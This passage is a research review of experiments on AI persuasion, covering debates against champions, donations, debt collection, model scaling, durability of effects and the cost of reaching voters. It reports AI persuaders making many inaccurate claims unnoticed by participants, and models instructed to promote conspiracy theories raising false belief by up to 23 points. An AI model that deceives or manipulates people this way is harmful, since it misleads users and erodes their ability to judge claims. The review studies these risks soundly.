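where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly a tripling, added 4.2 points, so b is 4.2/ln(37/12), or about 3.7. At that rate, one extra claim adds about 0.7 points to a conversation that has 5 claims but only 0.1 to one that has 37. Another tripling, to 111 claims, would add about 4 points and bring the total to about 18.

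Reading time would limit how many more claims the AI could present to participants. At 294 words per reply and 6.5 replies, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes nearly 8 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. Three times as many claims of the same length would take 23 minutes to read, and nine times as many would take more than an hour. Few people would read for that long, and even fewer would take it all in.

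This is only an illustration, because the two groups it compares differed in speed and message length as well as in claims. If we compare the full-speed AI with the uncoached debaters instead, tripling the claims adds only about 2.4 points.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, either, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or relied more on other methods. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-based ones.

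Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, more claims might raise the chance of including one that matters to the listener, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. If people respond to length alone, the AI is exploiting a weakness in their vigilance, but if they respond to the one argument that addresses their own doubt, it is doing what Mercier says a good persuader should do. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that varies the number of claims and their relevance separately.

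Researchers disagree about whether telling an AI to use facts makes it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told some chatbots to persuade with information and others simply to persuade. The information prompt made no overall difference. It seemed to help Claude, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Across 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved. These findings don't directly contradict the claim-density results, because chatbots told simply to persuade also make factual claims, but they suggest that information is not the only thing that makes an AI persuasive.

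Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude won partly by sounding certain, using words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the experiments with debaters, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for this difference did not reduce its lead.

### False claims went unnoticed

Participants in the debating experiments were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false information. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot, and about as closely associated with persuasion.

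Liu's quiz takers, by contrast, became warier when Claude argued against an answer they were sure of. Claude's claims contradicted an answer they already had in mind, whereas few people know enough about British policy to notice a wrong statistic.

The psychologist Tom Stafford is more optimistic. He called the success of fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness", as quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). In his newsletter piece *Language models are persuasive*, he acknowledges that rival sides may compete to find, misrepresent or invent facts that suit them, but doubts that this would make facts worthless.

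Responding to evidence is good news if it leads people to more accurate beliefs. The correlation of 0.05 suggests that whether it does will depend mainly on the persuader. Some AI systems in the experiments were more accurate than the humans, while others were much less accurate. A persuader willing to invent statistics would have faced little resistance from these participants.

### Asking for money

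The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also change what people did with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser, the AI or a control chatbot, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

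Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did (by 6 percentage points), but most of its 14.7p lead came from larger gifts among those who gave.

The canvassers had practised for a different task, since their firm had raised about £36.50 per donor, while people in the experiment were deciding whether to give up part of a small windfall. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a result about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donation decisions.

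AI did worse than humans in a study where people had more to lose. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both humans and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. The company generally kept AI callers on debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) and passed larger ones to humans within six days. The researchers compared debts just above and just below the cut-off, which should otherwise be similar. After a month, AI callers had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than humans, and the gap was still about 5 points after a year.

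The lender also randomly assigned some larger debts to AI or human callers for the first few days. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was an AI, and they were less likely to keep a promise they had made to an AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong.

The lender's AI dates from about 2021, before ChatGPT, so a current system would probably hold a conversation much better. The finding about promises may last longer, because better arguments might not change what people think they owe a machine. The donation experiment couldn't test this, because participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but its success rate fell by 80%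 when it said at the start that it was an AI. The labelling experiment, however, found no significant drop for policy arguments. People may judge an argument on its merits regardless of who makes it, but care who is asking when they have to give something up.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Campaign advertisements are another example of skilled human persuasion, since professionals make them and campaigns spend large sums to show them. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage with 12,988 Americans. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the same proposal with a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

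The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. Chatbots that argued against a minimum wage increase raised opposition by 13.6 points. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the rival advertisement. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated that advertisement's effect at 5.9 points, using its result from an earlier experiment and adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants.

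These figures are shares of people, so they aren't directly comparable with the scale points in the debating experiments. The advertisement's effect is much larger than the effects campaigns achieve in the field, because participants answered straight after watching it.

The chatbots also took several times as much of people's attention as the advertisement. A typical conversation had seven turns, and the chatbot's 614 words alone would take about two and a half minutes to read. The chatbots moved people about 1.5 times as far as the advertisement on immigration, so an advertiser who pays by the second might still prefer the video. But the comparison does show that people with attention to spare could be moved further than a professional advertisement moved them.

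In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 6,157 people, in which each chatbot argued against the participant's own view. Depending on the model, the share of participants who switched sides was 12 to 19 percentage points higher than in the control condition. People's stated opinions on a familiar political issue could therefore still shift considerably, at least during the survey.

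### Paid volunteers, strangers and text

Hackenburg and colleagues describe several limits of their experiments, including that participants had chosen to take part and received about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to keep reading. People who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently.

The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A friend, a doctor or a union representative starts with trust that neither the debaters nor the AI had. Mercier's theory predicts that such people would persuade best, so an AI that outdoes a stranger may still be less persuasive than someone the listener knows. The researchers add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they tested.

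All the conversations were in text, which suits an AI that can write 300 words almost instantly. Humans might do better in person, where rapport and presence may matter more. In earlier experiments, though, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

The chat system also slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker pasting prepared answers could send long messages much faster than the debaters did. If the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver, such a worker might close part of the gap without arguing any better.

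Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside the laboratory. Under a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and spreading ideas, Linch puts current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is partly about limits in the communication channel.

### Five to ten months later

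In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up survey. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The table gives the effects for the conversations covered by the follow-up, with 95% confidence intervals for the later figures.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) |
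|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI kept about a seventh of its effect, while the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

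The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but people who had talked to the AI were as likely to return for the attitude survey as those who had talked to humans. The remaining effect makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few people would keep that up for months. It also counts against the idea that the AI had merely overwhelmed people with claims they had no time to question, because attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'.

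With decay this steep, occasional conversations would hardly build on one another. If each conversation adds 12.9 points and about 15% of any gain survives for ten months, a conversation every ten months could never raise the total gain above about 15 points (12.9/(1 − 0.15)). More frequent conversations might produce a larger change, but the researchers did not test this.

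## How AI persuasion varies with the model, the method and time

The AI systems that beat champion debaters were those available in late 2025 and early 2026, and later ones may persuade better. If listeners set the limit on persuasion, its effects should level off as the persuader improves. Developers can improve an AI persuader by building a larger model, training it to persuade, giving it better instructions or telling it more about the listener. Researchers have tested each method separately, so we can see which gains are shrinking.

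### Larger models and single messages

In the spring of 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They collected 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues, written by 24 language models. Some of their 25,982 American participants read one of these messages, some read a message by a human, and a control group read nothing. The researchers measured a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Their fitted curve was

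effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(P/37.9)

where

- effect is the average shift in agreement, in percentage points;
- P is the number of parameters, in billions.

On this curve, a model with 7 billion parameters moves people by about 3.6 points, and each tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9, so a model with 700 billion moves them by about 9.4. Individual models varied widely around the curve, and some with only 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models of the time.

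A logarithmic curve flattens but has no maximum, and the researchers based their prediction of an "imminent ceiling" on the quality of the messages instead. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for these scores, model size no longer made a significant difference. The largest models already had perfect scores, so making them larger seemed unlikely to make them more persuasive. The researchers put the ceiling at about 12 points, but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

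That prediction covered only single written messages, and it wasn't obvious at the time that conversation would be much more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### Conversations with 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a much larger study, found that conversation did help. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the AI's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants could stop after two turns without losing their basic pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine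 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. So the limit on how far each model could move people with one message did not apply when it talked with similar people.

The table shows how much each change to the persuader added to its effect.

| Change | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
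| 10 times more computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| 100 times more computation in initial training | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

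The figures for 10 and 100 times more computation are predictions from the fitted line. Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all to converse in the same way. Among models companies had trained by their own methods, a tenfold increase in computation added only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Differences in the companies' training seem to have mattered more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size.

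The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made little difference. The second method used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how far a given reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the listener most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the far larger GPT-4o of August 2024. People with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without access to the biggest models.

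Commercial models gained less, possibly because the replies they drafted were too similar for choosing between them to matter much. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method understates what such training could do, because the replies to choose from were all written under the same instructions.

They also compared eight sets of instructions. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and those told to provide information moved them by 10.6. Deep canvassing, which had lasting effects when canvassers used it door to door in Miami, did worse than the basic instruction to persuade. It may work less well for a chatbot because it relies on exchanging personal stories.

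Giving the model information about the listener never increased persuasion by as much as one point, even when it included their age, party, political outlook and own explanation of their view. Tailoring arguments to the listener may still help. Even without these details, a chatbot can respond to what the person writes, which may be why the extra information added so little.

### Less accurate as well as more persuasive

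An AI system that the researchers had checked against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, it was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

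Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal information moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They moved people who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points. They also made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average combination made fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate.

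The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. So a persuader that found 22 true claims might do as well. Listeners' vigilance didn't weaken the effect of false claims enough to give accurate persuaders an advantage.

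### Voters in three countries

Opinions on policy proposals are fairly easy to change because many people hold them weakly. Lin and colleagues tested a harder case, preferences between election candidates, in a study that Nature published on the same day in December 2025. Their chatbots argued for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief conversations moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a regularly updated survey of this research, reports that part of the effect lasted more than a month.

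Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that the chatbots in the two studies often did better than television advertisements. In Hewitt's archive of campaign tests, however, the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved voting intentions by only 0.8 points, even when researchers asked voters immediately afterwards. A chatbot could therefore beat the average advertisement by a wide margin and still move few voters.

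*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes experiments that compared a chatbot using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements. According to the survey, the two were roughly equally persuasive for each person reached. In the later experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer chatbots moved opinion on immigration about one and a half times as far as an advertisement did. Better models may explain the difference, but the studies also used different advertisements and measures.

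The chatbots in Lin's study, like those in Hackenburg's, seem to have persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who worry that models' uneven knowledge leads them to spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when told to be truthful. The article also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This should have put them on guard, but their views still shifted. Knowing this could also have led some of them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

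### Getting people to act

Most of these experiments measured only opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Control participants talked to an AI about a neutral subject and then had the same chance to sign.

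The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study, with 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. In the first study, they also raised donations to the organisation by an average of 8p and made people 11.3 points more likely to leave money with it instead of switching to another charity. Some of the effect on signing may have come from asking people twice, because the control group rated their support for the petition beforehand, as everyone did, but were invited to sign it only once, at the end. Signing also takes little effort, so the results may not carry over to actions that take more.

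How much a method changed opinions only weakly predicted how well it got people to sign the petition. The correlation was 0.05 across the first study's 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across the second study's eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and a combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, raised it by 23.7.

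The correlations are imprecise because each rests on few points. With eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The difference in who responded is easier to interpret. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it.

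A limit on how far attitudes can move need not limit behaviour. Suppose a group of people already rate their support for a petition at 7 out of 7. No persuader can raise that rating, so the effect on their attitudes is zero. But if 20% of them would have signed anyway and 50% sign after a conversation, the effect on behaviour is 30 percentage points. Attitudes can also change without behaviour, as when someone's support for a policy rises from 30 to 45 out of 100 but they do nothing about it.

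Persuaders who want action can therefore look for people who already agree. Similarly, in the studies of Rwandan radio and Chinese political education, messages seemed to affect what people did, or were willing to do, without changing their beliefs much. A study that measured only attitudes would miss this kind of influence, however large its sample.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

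*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists have often explained such belief by the needs it meets, such as a wish for certainty or control, which implies that evidence should make little difference. Americans in the study described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same AI about something else.

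On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27% of the treated believers dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The researchers contacted participants in the first study again after ten days and two months, and detected no fading of the effect.

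Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal later attached a notice to the paper because Costello and colleagues had applied their rules for including participants inconsistently. In September 2026 they released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The corrected data still showed a drop in belief of about 20% that persisted for two months.

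The result supports Mercier's view that good arguments can change people's minds substantially. Earlier debunking may have failed because of the persuaders' limited knowledge, since few people know enough about, say, the collapse of the World Trade Center to answer a conspiracy theorist's specific points.

The effect was smaller when there was less evidence to use. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran similar conversations within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points in both cases. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more often urged people to wait before drawing conclusions.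 In both cases, the conversations reduced belief more than a written list of the known facts did.

### Talking people into them

The same method can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of these theories false.

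A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version had almost the same effects. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative. These results count against the idea that vigilance gives truth a clear advantage, at least when people can't check claims during the conversation.

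The truth had some advantages. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. People also seemed more careful about what they would say in public. In a later study, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 points, but arguing for one raised that share by at most 9 points, even when it changed private belief just as much.

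The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11. The AI sometimes argued against the theory it was meant to promote, because the facts supported the other side. But it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

Newer models varied widely in their effect on belief. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points. How much a model changes someone's belief can therefore depend on what its developer allows it to do.

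Some people were also easier to persuade than others. The researchers sorted participants by predicted susceptibility and compared belief in a theory after the AI argued for it with belief after the AI argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least susceptible quarter and 39.1 points in the most susceptible. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, while frequent AI users and, to a small extent, better-educated people were persuaded less. This is some evidence against Maynard's suggestion that well-educated people might be more vulnerable because they use AI more.

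Nobody knows how long these new false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them at once. After the correction, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

### How long the changes last

The effect in the conspiracy study persisted for two months, which is unusual. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the effect remained after five to ten months.

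Changes in feelings about political opponents seem to fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), American Democrats talked to a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The first group's warmth towards Republicans was 0.46 standard deviations higher than the control group's straight afterwards, but only 0.05 higher a week later, which was not statistically significant. Combining the later result with another of their experiments gave 0.12, so a small effect may have lasted.

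Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, assigned 1,983 Americans to a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them and claimed to belong to the other party, rather than one that agreed and claimed to belong to their own, narrowed the gap between their feelings towards the two parties by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up at least four weeks later, this effect and nearly all the others had disappeared.

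By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that were at least as large two weeks later. In this small study, 53 young people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were and then discussed some of them with a chatbot that pushed for a stricter or more lenient view. However, the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle even without persuasion. The researchers report checks that rule this out, but the result needs a larger study.

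| What the AI changed | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Moral judgements (47 people) | 2 weeks | All |
| Opinions on policies, 2025 study | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Opinions on policies, debating experiments | 5 to 10 months | About 15% |
| Gap in feelings towards the two parties | At least 4 weeks | Nothing detectable |
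| Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | About a tenth |

One possible explanation for the pattern is that a conspiracy theory often rests on particular pieces of evidence. Someone who learns why one of them is wrong has a reason to keep doubting the theory, much as people who understand the bat-and-ball puzzle don't go back to answering 10 cents. Warmth towards a political party doesn't rest on evidence in this way, and the next day's news may undo it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies in the table differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

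In all these studies, the researchers invited people back to answer questions, not to have another conversation on the same subject. The effect of repeated conversations would depend heavily on how fast each gain fades. If gains fade as fast as those on policy opinions did, monthly conversations would soon stop adding to the total change. If they last as well as the drop in conspiracy beliefs did, the total could keep growing until the person reached the end of the scale or there were no new arguments to make.

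### Flattening without a maximum

Several of these gains level off. Each increase in a model's size adds less persuasion than an equal increase before it, choosing the best reply helped commercial models much less than open ones, and eight different ways of asking for a signature produced results within 7.5 points of one another. But each result concerns only one way of improving the persuader. Larger models writing single messages seemed close to a limit, which models passed once they could converse and developers trained them differently.

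Projecting AI persuasion from model size alone can be misleading. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, raising the average effect from 9.4 to 15.9 points through size alone would take about 12,000 times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) reached 15.9 points with existing models by choosing the best ones and combining them with better instructions and training.

The questionnaire's capped scale also causes some of the flattening. Someone who already rates their agreement at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, however persuasive the message is. That can't be the main limit in the conspiracy experiments, where belief started at 55 on average and GPT-4o raised it by 13.6 points out of a possible 45.

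To find a limit set by the audience, researchers would need two persuaders of clearly different skill who moved similar people equally far. They would have to measure skill by something other than how far people moved, and no study so far has done this. A model's size is a poor substitute, since the two versions of GPT-4o were about equally large but differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of hard psychological limits on persuasion, but their data can't show where such a limit would be.

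The experiments also cover a narrow range of persuasion, since nearly all were single text conversations of about ten minutes with people who had agreed to take part. Even within that range, the newest results haven't clearly levelled off. The three newer models that promoted conspiracy theories moved belief by 16 to 23 points, compared with 12 to 14 for GPT-4o. But the newer models talked to a separate sample of people, who also had to write social media posts, so these differences in design may explain part of the gain.

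## Attention and exposure outside the laboratory

Researchers paid people in these experiments to talk to AI persuaders, whereas campaigns and advertisers usually have to win people's attention. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that research on AI persuasion rests mostly on short-term controlled experiments. These can show how people respond once they are listening, but not how many would have listened outside the experiment.

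In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it, so a campaign can fail at the first step even if its message would have persuaded everyone who read it.

### Mercier's case that attention is the bottleneck

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, used this distinction to argue that fears about AI-written misinformation were overblown. AI makes misleading content easier to produce, but producing it was already easy, and most of it goes unnoticed. People have limited attention, so producing more content doesn't make them read more of it. On this view, the main obstacle to spreading misinformation is reaching people, and better writing does little to help with that.

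Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that honest sources can use AI to improve their work, and that these sources start with a far larger audience. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, and AI makes the reliable ones 1% more appealing, the misleading ones would have to become 50% more appealing to gain as many extra readings. The three estimate that the increase in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misleading articles than for reliable ones.

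In their account, journalists, fact-checkers and experts have also built up norms that keep the news broadly accurate in rich democracies, which gives the public reason to trust it. People have always been able to manipulate photographs and film, and news organisations adapted. If readers judge a claim by who vouches for it, an unknown persuader will struggle to be heard, however well it writes.

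Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with many people and then misleading them, calling it "entirely speculative at the moment". Many people have since formed attachments to chatbots, although that doesn't mean anyone has used those attachments to mislead them.

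### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

The total effect of a message depends on how much it persuades each person and how many people it reaches. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that reach usually matters more because it varies much more. The most widely seen online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

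Figures from other studies fit this claim. In Hewitt's archive of campaign tests, an advertisement two standard deviations better than average was 2.3 times as persuasive as the average one in 2018, and 1.75 times as persuasive in the 2020 presidential race. The AI in the debating experiments moved people about three times as far as random laypeople did. A mediocre message that reached ten times as many people would have a larger total effect than any of these more persuasive messages, if each person paid it the same attention.

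That condition matters because a person can scroll past a post in a second, while the AI result came from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Persuasiveness and reach also affect each other, since people may share an interesting message or keep talking to an interesting chatbot. Tappin's comparison covers only the messages that people have produced so far, so it can't rule out a much better persuader.

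Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will still consume little political news when AI is everywhere, and that it will still be hard to change public opinion durably at scale. They expect AI to matter more in two other ways. It could let groups with few resources monitor people and produce content, which they previously couldn't afford to do. And governments that control AI development could build their preferred account of events into it. Such a government would have much less need to compete for attention, just as the Nazis no longer had to once they controlled German radio.

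### What it costs to start a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and four co-authors, Journal of Experimental Political Science, 2026) estimates the cost of both steps. It first compares a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. The cost estimates use the 5-point effect.

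They then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. Answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose 1%, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand views, each view costs 5 cents, so each vote costs $0.05/0.0005, or $100.

The researchers ran two sets of Meta advertisements to recruit people to talk to the chatbot. One set invited people to chat, and the other offered $1 for a conversation. They also calculated what it would cost to pay people on Prolific, the survey website.

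| Method | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on getting people to talk to it.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. If the conversations moved those people by 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement was about 0.044 points (0.0088 × 5), slightly less than the 0.05 points that the researchers assumed for the video. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the average to 0.09 points, while getting one viewer in ten to talk would raise it to 0.5.

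The claim that chatbots may be cheaper per vote than advertisements is much weaker than the evidence on response rates. It rests on the assumption that the video keeps 1% of its experimental effect in real life and the chatbot keeps all of it. If the video instead kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per vote, and the chatbot would cost seven to ten times as much. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost between about $340 and $530 per vote. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people on Prolific engaged with it more readily than people who came through Meta.

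Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so having a chatbot talk to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The researchers think these estimates may be too high, because people may respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

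### AI in elections from 2024 to 2026

Many commentators expected AI to disrupt the elections of 2024. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the predicted effects did not happen and that traditional influences mattered far more, including politicians' own willingness to lie. They gave five reasons:

- Mass persuasion is hard, whatever the tools.
- Audiences already have too much to read and watch.
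- Campaigns made limited use of AI to tailor messages, and tailoring has limited effects.
- Party loyalty, social background and other lasting influences shape most votes.
- People choose carefully whom to listen to and trust.

Competition for attention was fierce, since campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections.

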